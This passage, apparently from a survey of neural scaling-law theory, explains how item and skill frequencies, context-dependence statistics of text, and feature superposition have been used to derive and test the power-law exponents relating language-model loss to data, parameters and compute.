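The exponent is 0.5 for z = 2 and about 0.09 for z = 1.1, so a learner that cannot generalise can produce exponents as small as those of real networks. This result depends on how the item frequencies are distributed. If they fall exponentially with rank, the error falls as 1/D, and if all m items are equally common, the error falls exponentially, as e^(−D/m).

Hutter also used real text, the first 20,469 words of a book, to calculate the learning curve for a task that assigns each word to a class. More than half of the different words in this sample appeared only once. A power law fitted reasonably well at first, but the error later fell faster because the text contains a finite number of different words. Word frequencies also have a z of about 1, where the formula breaks down. It gives an exponent of zero, and the probabilities on an infinite list would not have a finite sum.

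Hutter called his model "totally unrealistic" as a model of deep learning, though he believed it captured a true reason for scaling with data. The learner can't apply what it knows about one item to another, and it has unlimited memory, so the model leaves out N.

### From items to skills

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, kept the list but replaced the items with skills, which they call quanta after the indivisible packets of energy in physics. A quantum might be a fact or a procedure such as adding two numbers, and many different passages can require the same one. They assume that a model either has a quantum or doesn't, that all well-trained models acquire the quanta in the same order, starting with the most useful, and that the k-th quantum helps with a share of predictions proportional to k^(−z). A larger model therefore differs from a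 smaller one only in having also acquired quanta further down the list.

To derive the loss, they assume that each prediction depends on one quantum. Let the average loss on the relevant predictions be b without the quantum and a with it. A model with the first n quanta has a loss of a, plus b − a times the share of predictions that depend on later quanta. That share is the same sum as in Hutter's model, so

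L − a ∝ n^(−(z−1))

and a is the irreducible loss. The quanta need not all save the same amount. If the loss without a quantum is −ln p_k, which is higher for rarer quanta, the power law only gains a slowly varying logarithmic factor.

The next step is to relate n to the resources. If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to N, and

α_N = z − 1

For data, Michaud and colleagues assume that a network needs at least τ examples of a quantum to learn it. A dataset of D examples contains about D·p_k examples of the k-th quantum, so the last one learned satisfies D·p_n = τ. This makes n proportional to (D/τ)^(1/z), and

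α_D = (z − 1)/z

which is Hutter's exponent. His learner is the case τ = 1, and a higher threshold makes the curve less noisy. (A later law for training on limited data builds on the same model.)

Training time also matters in a single pass over the data. If learning the k-th quantum takes a number of steps proportional to 1/p_k, the exponent for steps is again (z − 1)/z.

The exponent for data is smaller than the exponent for parameters because most additional examples use common quanta that the model has already learned. With z = 1.34, a model with ten times the parameters can hold ten times as many quanta, which cuts the reducible loss to 46 percent of its previous value. Ten times the data provides enough examples of rarer quanta for the model to learn 5.6 times as many in total, which cuts the reducible loss to 56 percent.

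### The predicted exponents and the measured ones

Eliminating z from the two formulas gives α_D = α_N/(1 + α_N), which anyone can check without knowing what the quanta are:

| Fit | Measured α_N | Predicted α_D | Measured α_D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla, original | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| Chinchilla, replication | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.37 |
| Kaplan and colleagues | 0.076 | 0.071 | 0.095 |

The first row looks encouraging, but in the other two α_D is larger than α_N, which the theory rules out. Kaplan's exponents are also a poor test, as they were for the manifold formula, because they were fitted without accounting for the irreducible loss. Michaud and colleagues compared their formula with exponents from many earlier studies and judged the data too messy to support or contradict it.

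Even a perfect match would not show that models learn separate skills. The fixed-feature theory of the previous section, applied to a single pass over the data, also predicts an α_D of 0.25 from an α_N of 0.34. The mathematics is the same because learning the k-th mode takes training time proportional to k^(1+a), with 1 + a in place of z. Distinguishing skills from modes requires looking at individual tasks and predictions rather than the average loss.

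### Hundreds of small jumps

Michaud and colleagues first did this on an artificial task, called multitask sparse parity, in which they knew the skills. The parity of a group of bits is 1 if the group contains an odd number of ones, and 0 otherwise. Each input had 100 ordinary bits and 500 control bits, of which exactly one was on. The active control bit indicated one of 500 subtasks, and each subtask was to compute the parity of its own three ordinary bits. The network had to learn from examples which three bits each subtask used. The k-th subtask appeared with a frequency proportional to k^(−1.4).

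They trained networks with one hidden layer of 10 to 500 neurons, on datasets of 10,000 to 5 million examples. The average loss fell roughly as a power law in parameters, data and training steps. The loss on each subtask stayed flat for a while and then dropped, with more frequent subtasks generally dropping first. The average was smooth because it combined hundreds of these drops, which happened at different times.

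The experiment shows that the mechanism can work in a real network, but Michaud and colleagues had built the separate skills and their frequencies into the data. The measured exponents also deviated from the theory. With z = 1.4, the exponent for training steps should have been 0.29, but they measured 0.45. One reason is that rare subtasks took less time to learn than expected, with learning time growing as p_k^(−0.81) instead of p_k^(−1). This correction raises the predicted exponent only to about 0.35, which explains less than half of the gap.

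When they varied z, α_N was below the prediction for small z and above it for large z, while α_D was well above the prediction for small z. They suspect the gap in α_D arose because they stopped training when the average test loss was lowest, before the network had learned every subtask it could. When they also counted the subtasks learned after that point, the number learned grew roughly as D^(1/z), as predicted.

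### Skills inside a language model

Nobody has a list of the skills that language modeling requires. Michaud and colleagues began with the losses on single tokens in Pythia, a family of language models of different sizes trained on the same text. On about 10 million tokens of unseen text, losses near zero were by far the most common, and larger models had more of them. Most of the average loss came from tokens with losses of 5 to 10 bits (3.5 to 7 nats). The losses did not fall into two groups like those on the parity task, where a network has either solved a subtask or not.

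Michaud and colleagues then followed single tokens from the smallest model to the largest. On some tokens the loss dropped at one size, as the theory says it should when the prediction depends on one quantum. More often it dropped at several sizes. Borrowing terms from genetics, they call a prediction monogenic if one quantum determines it and polygenic if several contribute, and they suggest that most tokens are polygenic.

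This makes the hypothesis hard to refute, because a sharp drop counts as one quantum and a gradual decline as many. Michaud and colleagues concede that a smooth underlying process might be the simpler explanation. The sharp drops could also be noise, since they did not have several training runs for each model size. (Whether whole abilities appear suddenly is a further dispute, in which the choice of measure matters.)

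In their most direct test, Michaud and colleagues tried to find the quanta by clustering tokens. The gradient for a token lists how a small change to each parameter would change the loss on that token. If a model uses the same internal mechanism for two predictions, their gradients should point in similar directions. The researchers took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model, with 19 million parameters, predicted with a loss below 0.1 nats. They left out many tokens that the model could have copied from earlier in the text, and grouped the rest by the similarity of their gradients.

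Many of the clusters made sense. One contained predictions of the next number in a sequence, whatever the numbers were. Most contained a single predicted token, though usually for a consistent reason. For example, one cluster from a second small model, trained on children's stories, contained commas that followed opening phrases like "One day".

If the clusters are quanta, their sizes should fall with rank k as k^(−z). Michaud and colleagues excluded the largest Pythia model, which did not fit the trend, and found that the total loss of the others fell with an exponent of 0.083, which implies a z of 1.08. From the cluster sizes between ranks 100 and 1,000, they estimated a z of 1.24, with an uncertainty of 0.2 or more because the slope depends on the number of clusters chosen and some of the curves were not clean power laws. They describe the agreement as tentative and very rough.

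The test cannot distinguish a scaling exponent of 0.08 from one of 0.34, because Chinchilla's α_N implies a z of 1.34, which is also within 0.2 of the measured value. Michaud and colleagues also tried the method on their parity task, where they knew z was 1.4, and got about 1.1. That error is larger than the difference between the candidate values of z for language. The clusters are better evidence that language models reuse identifiable mechanisms than that the frequencies of those mechanisms explain the exponent.

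### How many parameters a skill costs

The quantization model assumes that every skill takes up the same number of parameters. Cabannes, Dohmatob and Bietti (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Associative Memories*, derived the capacity of a specific storage mechanism, which some transformer layers resemble. Their memory is a d-by-d matrix that links inputs to outputs, for example a phrase to the word that completes it. Each input and output has a random vector with d entries. To store a pair, one multiplies every entry of the output's vector by every entry of the input's vector and adds the resulting table to the matrix. To recall the output, one applies the matrix to the input's vector and picks the output whose vector best matches the result.

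Stored pairs interfere because random vectors overlap slightly, and the matrix can hold only about d of them. If the inputs have frequencies proportional to k^(−z) and the matrix stores the most frequent pairs at equal strength, the share of wrong answers is, up to constants and logarithmic factors,

D^(−(z−1)/z) + d^(−(z−1))

The first term comes from pairs that never appeared in the data, and the second from pairs that did not fit. Cabannes and colleagues proved that, with random vectors, no other way of weighting the pairs gives a better exponent in d. They point out that the two terms recover Hutter's law for data and the quantization model's law for capacity. (The exponent z − 1 also appears in a theory of superposition, for networks that represent only their most frequent features.)

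The exponents for capacity match only when capacity is measured by d, which is not the number of parameters. The matrix has d² entries and stores about d pairs, so each pair needs about d parameters, and this number rises as the memory grows. In terms of N, the exponent is (z − 1)/2, half of what the quantization model predicts. If language models stored skills in this way, Chinchilla's α_N of 0.34 would imply a z of 1.68 and an α_D of 0.40, instead of the 0.25 that the quantization model predicts. The relation between the two exponents therefore depends on how many parameters each skill needs, which nobody has measured in a language model.

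The exponent also depends on training. If the matrix stores each pair with a strength proportional to its frequency, the exponent in d drops from z − 1 to (z − 1)/(2z), or from 1 to 1/4 when z = 2. A single training step on a very large batch of examples produces this kind of storage, because frequent pairs contribute more to the update.

### Why a skill appears suddenly

The quantization model also takes it for granted that skills arrive abruptly. Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, derived the abruptness from gradient descent. In their model, the output is a sum of ready-made skill functions, and two parameters, a_k and b_k, multiply the k-th one. The product a_k·b_k measures how far the model has learned the skill, from near 0 to 1. The gradient for each parameter is proportional to the other, so while both are small, both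 grow slowly. As one grows it speeds up the other, until the product approaches 1. With a learning rate η and a starting value r, the product after t steps is

1/(1 + (1/r − 1)·e^(−2η·p_k·t))

This is an S-shaped curve. Frequency enters only through p_k·t, so all skills follow the same curve, and a skill that is half as frequent takes twice as long. Adding up the curves gives the same exponents as the quantization model, and Nam and colleagues proved them along with the coefficients and the conditions under which each holds. They also obtained the exponent for computation, which they count as parameters times training steps:

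α_C = (z − 1)/(z + 1)

The best use of a compute budget is to train a model with room for N skills just long enough to learn the N-th. With z = 1.34, α_C is 0.145, the same as in the fixed-feature theory.

Real networks do not start with skill functions and must learn them. To account for this, Nam and colleagues trained a two-layer network on a single parity task and found that it learned about 22 times more slowly than the solvable model. With that one correction, the model predicted when a network trained on five parity tasks would learn each of them. Similar one-parameter corrections worked for the amount of data and the size of the network, and a small transformer gave an equivalent result for training time. Five skills are too few to test a scaling law, but the experiment supports the claim that a skill's frequency determines when a network learns it, at least under ordinary gradient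 descent, which Nam and colleagues used in most runs.

### Skills that compete

Developers usually train language models with Adam or a similar optimizer, which adapts the step size so that parameters with small gradients still move. According to *Physics of Skill Learning* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), this is why the quantization model usually underestimates the exponent for training steps. The researchers used Adam to train a network on two independent parity tasks, one ten times as frequent as the other. The rarer task took only about twice as long to learn, not ten times. Rapid progress on it began just as the network finished learning the common one, which the researchers call the Domino effect.

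To explain it, Liu and colleagues consider a simplified version of Adam that moves every parameter by the same fixed amount, using only the sign of its gradient to choose the direction. While the network is learning a common skill, that skill has the largest gradients and determines nearly all the signs, so rarer skills have little influence. Once the network has mastered the common skill, its gradient vanishes and the next skill determines the signs. The steps are as large as before, so the next skill takes about as long to learn as the first, however rare it is.

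The Domino model turns this into a rule for skills of very unequal frequency. The network learns them strictly one after another, and each takes the same time. The number of skills learned after S steps is therefore proportional to S, rather than to S^(1/z) as in the quantization model. The exponent for steps becomes z − 1, the same as α_N. In a single pass over the data, steps and tokens are proportional, so the Domino model predicts an α_D of 0.34 for Chinchilla, between the original estimate of 0.28 and the replication's 0.37. On the parity task with z = 1.4, it predicts 0.40, much closer to the measured 0.45 than the quantization model's 0.29.

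Liu and colleagues don't claim that it fully describes scaling. In new runs of multitask sparse parity with several settings of Adam, the exponents for the best settings tended to lie between (z − 1)/z and z − 1. One setting consistently lowered α_N. The frequencies in the data were the same for every setting, so they alone cannot determine the exponents.

Both models predict exponents of zero when z = 1, the value for word frequencies. Liu and colleagues' more detailed Geometry model avoids this. It assigns each skill a direction in the space of the network's parameters, and the network's skill level is the distance it has moved in that direction. When there are more skills than parameters, the directions can't all be perpendicular, so skills share parameters, and progress on one helps some others and sets back the rest. In simulations with 1,000 skills, α_N was consistently larger than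 z − 1, and it was about 0.34 when z = 1.

The match with Chinchilla is striking but may be a coincidence. Nobody has shown that skills have the same frequency exponent as words, and the simulated power law held only up to about 250 parameters. The exponent for training steps also changed with the optimizer.

### Skills that build on one another

In the Domino and Geometry models, skills compete, but each skill still contributes separately to the loss, and a network could learn it without the others. Michaud and colleagues had called this independence a limitation and suggested that skills might instead form a hierarchy, in which some require others.

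Liu and colleagues tested the idea with three equally frequent parity tasks. The first two were each the parity of a different pair of bits, and the third was the parity of all four. The network began to make progress on the third as soon as it had mastered the first two, as one would expect if it combined their answers. To rule out that parity of four bits is simply slow to learn, they replaced the third task with the parity of four unrelated bits, which the network learned much later. A skill's frequency therefore doesn't alone determine when a network learns it, because the network may have already learned useful parts of it.

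The Resource model, a simplified version of the Geometry model, can include such dependence. Each skill's share of a common learning capacity is proportional to its frequency times the amount of the skill left to learn. A skill with prerequisites receives almost nothing until the network has learned them. In one simulated chain of three skills, the network learned the rarest first and the most frequent last, the reverse of the order in the quantization model. If such chains are common in language, skill frequencies alone do not determine which skills a model has learned or what the exponent is.

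A hierarchy in the data can remove the power law. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) contrasts Hutter's items with data generated by a hidden hierarchy of rules. With v symbols, m ways to expand each and h levels of rules, a network needs on the order of v·m^h examples to infer the rules. Its learning curve is a single S-shape centred near that number. Experiments with image-recognition networks confirmed this. A power law in such data would have to come from something else, such as unequal frequencies of the rules.

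Testing any of these models on language would require a list of the skills in real text, with their frequencies and prerequisites. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they have no method for producing one. Apart from the rough estimate based on gradient clusters, researchers have had to infer z for language from the scaling exponent it is supposed to explain.

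## The view that exponents reflect how far back a model can use context

In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) derive α_D from two quantities that are easier to measure than the frequencies of skills. They start from the idea that a word depends on the words before it, but less on those further back. A model needs a lot of data to learn the weaker, more distant dependencies, so as the dataset grows, it can use a longer stretch of context, which leaves less uncertainty about the next token.

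### Two statistics of text

Imagine an ideal predictor that knows the true probabilities of the language but sees only the last n tokens. If it sees only "of", it can do little. If it sees "Paris is the capital of", it is nearly certain. Its average loss is the conditional entropy H_n, which can only fall or stay the same as n grows. Cagnetta and colleagues assume that it approaches its limit H_∞, the irreducible loss, as a power law:

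H_n − H_∞ ∝ n^(−γ)

With a γ of 0.325, for example, doubling the context removes about a fifth of the remaining excess.

The other statistic is the correlation between tokens at a given distance. The word "rain" makes "umbrella" much more likely a few words later, but only slightly more likely a page later. To measure this, one counts how often each token appears exactly n positions after each other token, and subtracts the frequency expected if the two were unrelated. The differences form a table with a row and a column for each token in the vocabulary. Cagnetta and colleagues summarise the table by its largest singular value, which measures the strongest pattern in it, and assume that this value falls as n^(−β).

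### The prediction horizon

As with the table of word pairs in the first section, estimates from D tokens have a random error of order D^(−1/2). A correlation weaker than this error looks the same as chance. The most distant usable token is therefore the one for which the two are equal, n^(−β) ≈ D^(−1/2). Solving for n gives the prediction horizon:

n* ∝ D^(1/(2β))

With β = 0.88, ten times the data makes the horizon 3.7 times as long.

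Now suppose that a model makes perfect use of every token within its horizon and no use of any token beyond it. Its loss is then H_n at n = n*, so its reducible loss is proportional to (n*)^(−γ). Substituting the horizon gives D^(−γ/(2β)), or

α_D = γ/(2β)

Real models do not use the context perfectly, so the result needs a further assumption, that they learn quickly within the horizon. The token at distance n can lower the loss by the difference between H_(n−1) and H_n, which is proportional to n^(−γ−1). It becomes usable once D exceeds a threshold proportional to n^(2β). Suppose that beyond this threshold the model still misses a fraction (n^(2β)/D)^δ of the possible gain, where a larger δ means faster learning. Adding up the missed gains over all distances within the horizon leads to

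α_D = min(δ, γ/(2β))

If δ is larger than γ/(2β), most of the missed gain comes from tokens near the horizon and shrinks at the same rate as the rest of the reducible loss, so the exponent depends only on the text. If δ is smaller, the model detects dependencies faster than it learns to use them, and the exponent depends on how the model learns. Cagnetta and colleagues expect this slow case for kernel methods, shallow networks and models that count word sequences.

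Fast learning is a strong assumption. Detecting that two tokens are correlated is much easier than learning how twenty tokens together determine the next. Cagnetta and colleagues used a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens, which allows 67 million possible pairs but 550 billion possible sequences of three. They think deep networks can get from pairs to whole contexts based on work with artificial languages.

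### How pairs can reveal a hierarchy

*How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (2023) introduced the random hierarchy model, a simple artificial grammar. It replaces a starting symbol with a short string of s symbols, then replaces each of those in the same way, for a fixed number of levels. Each symbol has m possible expansions, and no two symbols share an expansion. The rules are chosen at random and then stay fixed. The learner receives only the final string, much as a reader sees words but not the noun phrases and verb phrases that contain them.

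Cagnetta and Wyart (2024), in *Towards a theory of how the structure of language is acquired*, trained networks to predict the last token of such strings. Two tokens far apart usually share an ancestor only high up in the tree. Each extra level multiplies the distance by s and divides the correlation by m, so the correlation falls with distance roughly as a power law with β = log m/log s. In one of their languages, each level had 32 symbols, s was 2 and m was 8. Detecting the correlations one level further up in that language takes m², or 64, times as many examples.

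The correlations also reveal the hidden symbols. All the pairs that one hidden symbol can produce have the same correlation with the last token, just as "the dog" and "a cat" tend to precede similar verbs. A learner can therefore group these pairs, treat each group as a single symbol and look for pairs of the new symbols. For a string of 16 tokens, this strategy needs on the order of 10^8 examples, compared with about 10^15 for a learner that counted every sequence separately.

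In the hierarchical data of the previous section, a network's learning curve was a single S-shape, because a class label depends on the whole tree. Predicting the next token is different, since each level of the tree helps on its own. The loss falls in steps, and each step leaves a fraction f of the excess, where f is m divided by v^(s−1) and v is the number of symbols per level. Together the steps follow a power law with

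α_D = log(1/f)/(2·log m)

For the language above, f is 1/4 and the exponent is 1/3. The general formula also gives 1/3, because γ is 2 and β is 3. A hierarchy can thus produce a power law even when all its rules are equally frequent.

Transformers trained on this language showed the steps at roughly the predicted dataset sizes. When Cagnetta and Wyart shortened the context window, the loss followed the same curve at first but levelled off after the steps that the window allowed, so the later improvement had come from using more context. They also found that, at the predicted dataset sizes, some activations in convolutional networks stopped depending on which expansion of a hidden symbol appeared in the input, but still changed when the symbol itself did. This is good evidence that the networks represent hidden symbols, though nobody has proved that gradient descent follows the grouping strategy.

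Cagnetta and Wyart then tested the idea on Shakespeare's plays and Wikipedia articles, split into single characters. In the plays, the correlation fell with distance n as n^(−1.4), so a context window of n characters should limit the loss only once D exceeds about n^2.8. The losses of models with different windows levelled off in line with this prediction. However, they took the exponent of the loss from the learning curves. The later theory adds γ, which makes it possible to predict that exponent.

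### Tests on stories and encyclopedia articles

Cagnetta and colleagues tested the prediction on TinyStories, a set of short children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and on WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles. Most of their models were GPT-2-style transformers. They trained separate models for each dataset size, with several passes over the data. To make sure that D rather than N limited performance, they checked whether larger models would do better.

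They estimated β by counting pairs of tokens. Most long contexts never occur twice, so they couldn't estimate H_n by counting and instead measured how well their trained models predicted a token from the n tokens before it. A model's loss can't be lower than H_n, and for short contexts the loss stopped changing as D grew, so it was probably close to H_n. Other kinds of models approached the same curve on TinyStories, including Mamba, which is not a transformer, and a system that looks up exact word sequences. This supports treating γ as a property of the text, even though measuring it requires a trained model.

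| | TinyStories | WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| γ | 0.325 ± 0.003 | 0.265 ± 0.016 |
| β | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.94 ± 0.16 |
| Predicted α_D | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |
| Measured α_D, first 5 dataset sizes | 0.177 to 0.195 | 0.132 to 0.155 |
| Measured α_D, first 8 dataset sizes | 0.173 to 0.185 | 0.147 to 0.161 |
| Measured α_D, first 12 dataset sizes | 0.149 to 0.175 | not available |

The measured ranges are 95 percent confidence intervals, and all of them overlap with the predictions. The theory also correctly predicts that the exponent is smaller for WikiText. This is a much stricter test than any the manifold and skill theories have passed for language, and the prediction uses no numbers from the learning curve it describes.

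The agreement is uneven. On TinyStories, the measured exponent falls as the fit includes larger datasets. With all twelve sizes, the interval's midpoint is about 0.16, below the predicted range. For WikiText, the central estimate of γ rests on only three context lengths, because the losses at longer ones had not settled.

The derivation concerns the reducible loss, but Cagnetta and colleagues fitted both γ and the measured α_D as straight lines on logarithmic axes, without subtracting a constant for the irreducible loss. The omission lowers both exponents, so comparing them still tests the mechanism. It could also explain the downward drift. But 0.185 and 0.141 are not directly comparable to exponents of the reducible loss, such as Chinchilla's 0.28. This complicates the later question of how to reconcile the two values with measured exponents near one third.

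### The collapse of the curves

The theory also predicts the shape of whole learning curves. Plotting the average loss on tokens that have exactly n tokens of context against D gives a different curve for each n, because longer contexts lead to lower losses but take more data to use. If the horizon explains these differences, dividing D by n^(2β) and multiplying the loss by n^γ should make the curves coincide.

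On both datasets, the curves for GPT-2-style models fell close to a single line. This is a harder test than matching one slope, because the same two exponents have to align many curves at once. The alignment got worse when the researchers moved β outside its margin of error, although they judged this by eye.

A transformer modeled on Meta's LLaMA was an exception. Cagnetta and colleagues trained it only on TinyStories, and its curves aligned best with a β of 0.6 to 0.7, well below the 0.88 they had measured in the text. They consider the discrepancy unimportant because the model's overall loss still fell at about the predicted rate. But a β of 0.65 in the formula would give an α_D of 0.25, so the two tests give inconsistent results for this model. β is supposed to be a property of the text, so it shouldn't change with the architecture.

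The researchers also checked the assumption of fast learning, using a GPT-2-style model trained on TinyStories. For contexts of up to 12 tokens, they looked only at datasets at least ten times the size needed to use the whole context, so any further improvement had to come from better use of tokens already within the horizon. After they subtracted an estimated floor for each context length, the remaining loss always fell faster than D^(−0.185). This supports the assumption for short contexts, but the comparison is somewhat lenient because the exponent 0.185 came from fits without a floor.

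The main limitation is the length of the horizons. Even with the largest datasets, they reached only a few tens of tokens, enough for dependencies within a few sentences. Current systems can read 100,000 tokens or more at once and train on trillions of tokens. There is already a reason to doubt a simple extrapolation, because the correlations in WikiText follow one power law up to a distance of about 32 tokens and a different one after that. According to the theory, α_D should change once the horizon passes that distance. (What happens when the horizon reaches the end of the context window matters for where the power law should stop.)

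### A network that learns beyond the horizon

If γ and β alone determined the exponent, no better architecture could improve it. Cagnetta, Favero and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages*, found a counterexample in the random hierarchy model. They compared transformers with convolutional networks, an older design best known from image recognition, and the convolutional networks improved with twice the exponent:

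| | Data needed for each further level | α_D |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | m² times as much | log(1/f)/(2·log m) |
| Convolutional network | m times as much | log(1/f)/log m |

For a language with 16 symbols per level and 4 expansions of each, these exponents are 0.5 and 1.

The advantage comes from weight sharing. A convolutional network applies the same small filter at every position, so what it learns about pairs near the end of the string also works at the beginning. Once it can recognise the nearest hidden symbols, it can recognise all symbols at that level. It can then relate the last token to distant hidden symbols, which correlate with it more strongly than the visible tokens do. The network can therefore use distant context before correlations between distant visible tokens are distinguishable from noise.

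To confirm this explanation, the researchers removed the weight sharing but kept the rest of the layout, so each filter still received only neighbouring inputs. The resulting network improved as fast as the convolutional one for the first two steps of the loss, then slowed to the transformer's rate. They also ruled out the choice of optimizer as the cause. Training a transformer with plain gradient descent instead of Adam delayed its progress by a constant factor but did not change the exponent, as it had in the experiments with competing skills.

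Convolutional networks are unlikely to have the same advantage on real text, because the researchers matched the number of layers and the filter size to the tree, and sentences do not all share one tree. The researchers suggest that transformers may benefit from their flexibility when the shape of the tree varies. Still, the result shows that γ/(2β) is not a strict limit for every learner. Some rules in language work at any distance, such as reusing a name that has already appeared. A language model might gain something similar by learning such a rule from nearby examples and applying it to distant ones. The experiments with horizons of a few tens of tokens can't show whether this happens over thousands.

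### From word frequencies to a limit on learning

In *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis*, Dębowski (2025) connects the statistics of text to neural scaling without assuming that correlations fall with distance. He starts from Zipf's law, the power law for word frequencies, with an exponent z slightly above 1.

Heaps' law describes how the number of different words grows with the length of a text. It follows from Zipf's law by the same reasoning as Hutter's learning curve. After t tokens, roughly the t^(1/z) most common words have occurred, so new words keep appearing, but less and less often.

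The next link is a conjecture that Wolfgang Hilberg, a German engineer, proposed in 1990 after re-examining Claude Shannon's measurements of how predictable English is. According to Hilberg's hypothesis, the total uncertainty of a text of t tokens is

h·t + A·t^θ

where A is a coefficient and θ is between 0 and 1. The first term is the irreducible uncertainty of h per token. The second represents things that a reader has to learn once and can then reuse, such as names and facts. An additional token adds h plus an amount proportional to t^(−(1−θ)), so Hilberg's hypothesis is another way of saying that H_n approaches its limit as a power law, with γ = 1 − θ. Hilberg guessed that θ was 0.5, from texts of at most about 100 characters. Later estimates, based on how well a compression program shrinks large collections of text, are about 0.8 for several languages.

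Dębowski gets from Heaps' law to Hilberg's by using an artificial source called the Santa Fe process. Each token consists of a number and a bit, and the bit for a given number is always the same. A token can be read as a statement that a certain fact is true or false. The first mention of a fact gives one bit of new information about it and later mentions give none, so the total grows with the number of different facts mentioned. Hutter's memorising learner faces essentially this kind of data. Dębowski presents the process as an abstraction of how texts refer to facts, not as a realistic model of language. Relying on it is the least general step of the argument.

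The last step holds for almost any source. A model cannot know more about new text than its training text reveals. If even an ideal reader of D tokens would have an excess uncertainty proportional to D^(−(1−θ)), the model's loss can't fall faster than that. A similar argument applies to parameters. The reusable information in D tokens grows as D^θ, so a model that can store an amount N has room for what about N^(1/θ) tokens would teach it. The limits are

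α_D ≤ 1 − θ

α_N ≤ (1 − θ)/θ

With θ = 0.8, the upper limits on the exponents are 0.2 and 0.25. If θ equals 1/z, these limits match the exponents that the quantization model predicts. Kaplan's exponents of 0.095 and 0.076 are within the limits, but Chinchilla's 0.28 and 0.34 exceed them. Either θ is lower for Chinchilla's training text, or one of the assumptions fails. Dębowski warns that the number of parameters is an imperfect measure of how much information a model can store. His treatment of computation is more tentative, because he measures computation by the information it adds to the model.

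The limit on α_D is compatible with the horizon theory. Since γ = 1 − θ, the limit means that α_D can't exceed γ. The horizon theory's exponent, γ/(2β), is below γ as long as β is greater than one half, as both measured values are. Its exponent is lower because the usable context grows more slowly than D, whereas the ideal learner in Dębowski's argument can use all of its training text.

The two accounts still differ on whether distance matters. In the simplest Santa Fe process, the source picks each fact independently of the previous ones, so a fact from a million tokens ago is as useful as one from the last sentence, but the loss follows a power law anyway. A power law in the loss, or even in H_n, is therefore not evidence that a growing horizon causes the improvement. The best evidence that it does is the collapse of the curves for different context lengths, which does not follow from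 Dębowski's limits.

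## The view that the network and its loss function set the exponent

The theories of manifolds, skills and context all attribute the exponents to the data. Since 2025, Yizhou Liu and Jeff Gore of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology have argued, with several co-authors, that the exponents of language models come instead from how the network packs features into its internal vectors, uses its layers, and turns scores into probabilities. Most properties of the text would then affect only the coefficients. They treat width, depth and training time as separate resources, each with its own power law, and derive the exponents for N, D and C from those laws.

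### Width and overlapping features

Language models typically have vocabularies of 50,000 tokens or more, but each of their internal vectors has only a few thousand entries. A space with w dimensions can hold at most w mutually perpendicular directions, so a model can't give every token its own perpendicular direction, let alone every concept. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, studied how this shortage affects a model's loss.

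They adapted a toy model from researchers at the AI company Anthropic. Each input is a list of numbers, one for each of n features, and most of them are zero. Feature k is present with probability p_k. The network adds up the vectors of the features that are present and stores the sum, a vector with w entries, where w is the network's width. To recover each number in the original list, it measures how far the stored vector points along that feature's own vector, adds an adjustable constant and replaces negative results with zero. The loss is the squared difference between the recovered list and the original. The model has no transformer layers and does not predict the next token, which isolates the error caused by limited width.

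One solution, the ideal case of what Liu and colleagues call weak superposition, is to give the w most frequent features perpendicular vectors and ignore the rest. The loss is then proportional to the total frequency of the ignored features. If the frequency of the k-th most common feature falls as k^(−z), the loss falls as w^(−(z−1)), as in the quantization model. If frequencies fall in some other way, the loss doesn't follow a power law.

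Under strong superposition, every feature has a vector with a length of about 1, and the vectors overlap. The overlap of two vectors is their dot product, which is 0 if they are perpendicular and 1 if they coincide. When only feature j is present, the readout for another feature i should be zero, but it is proportional to the overlap between their vectors, so the squared error is proportional to the squared overlap.

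Geometry determines how large the overlaps are. The squares of a unit vector's components along w perpendicular axes add up to 1, so they average 1/w. A second vector that points in a random direction is as good an axis as any other, so the average squared overlap between random vectors is also 1/w. Careful arrangement hardly helps. According to a known bound, the largest squared overlap among ν unit vectors is at least

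(ν − w)/(w·(ν − 1))

which approaches 1/w when ν is much larger than w. The loss should therefore fall as 1/width, and feature frequencies do not appear in the calculation. At a width of 1,000 a typical overlap is about 0.03, and at 4,000 it is half as large.

Liu and colleagues compared the two cases on the same data by varying weight decay, a common setting that normally shrinks the parameters slightly at every training step. With enough decay, the vectors of rare features shrink to zero because those features don't appear often enough to rebuild them. With negative decay, which in their version pulls every vector towards a length of 1, all features keep their vectors. The lengths cluster near 0 and 1, so the features a network represents are easy to count.

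Their largest experiment had 10,240 features and widths from 8 to 1,024. The feature frequencies fell with rank as a power law, exponentially or linearly. Under weak superposition, only the power-law frequencies gave a power-law loss. Under strong superposition all three did, with exponents of 1.0 ± 0.1, 1.01 ± 0.05 and 0.89 ± 0.05, and the losses were lower at the same width. Changing how many features were present at once altered the coefficient but not the exponent. In this model, at least, a scaling law needs no power law in the data. (Experiments on random graphs point the same way.)

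The exception is data whose feature frequencies fall very steeply. Only about w²/2 vectors can keep their mutual overlaps near the minimum. If there are more features, the network spreads out the vectors of the frequent ones and crowds the rest together, so they overlap heavily. The total frequency of the crowded features falls as (w²)^(−(z−1)), or w^(−2(z−1)). In the experiments, the exponent for width was roughly the larger of 1 and 2(z − 1), so it stayed near 1 until z reached about 1.5 and then rose.

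Liu and colleagues observed this rule but did not derive it. It is slightly odd, because when two power laws are added, the one that falls more slowly should dominate in wide networks, which would give the smaller exponent. They suggest that training determines which features carry the remaining error. When feature frequencies fall steeply, training keeps the error low on the most frequent features and leaves most of it with the rare ones.

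### Overlaps in real language models

Liu and colleagues then examined four families of open models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia) with roughly 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token as a feature and took its vector from the output matrix, which converts a model's final internal vector into a score for every token. No token had a vector near zero, so by the toy model's criterion all four families are in strong superposition. The mean squared overlap fell roughly as 1/width, but the data were too noisy for a fit. Token frequencies had a z close to 1, well below the steep range.

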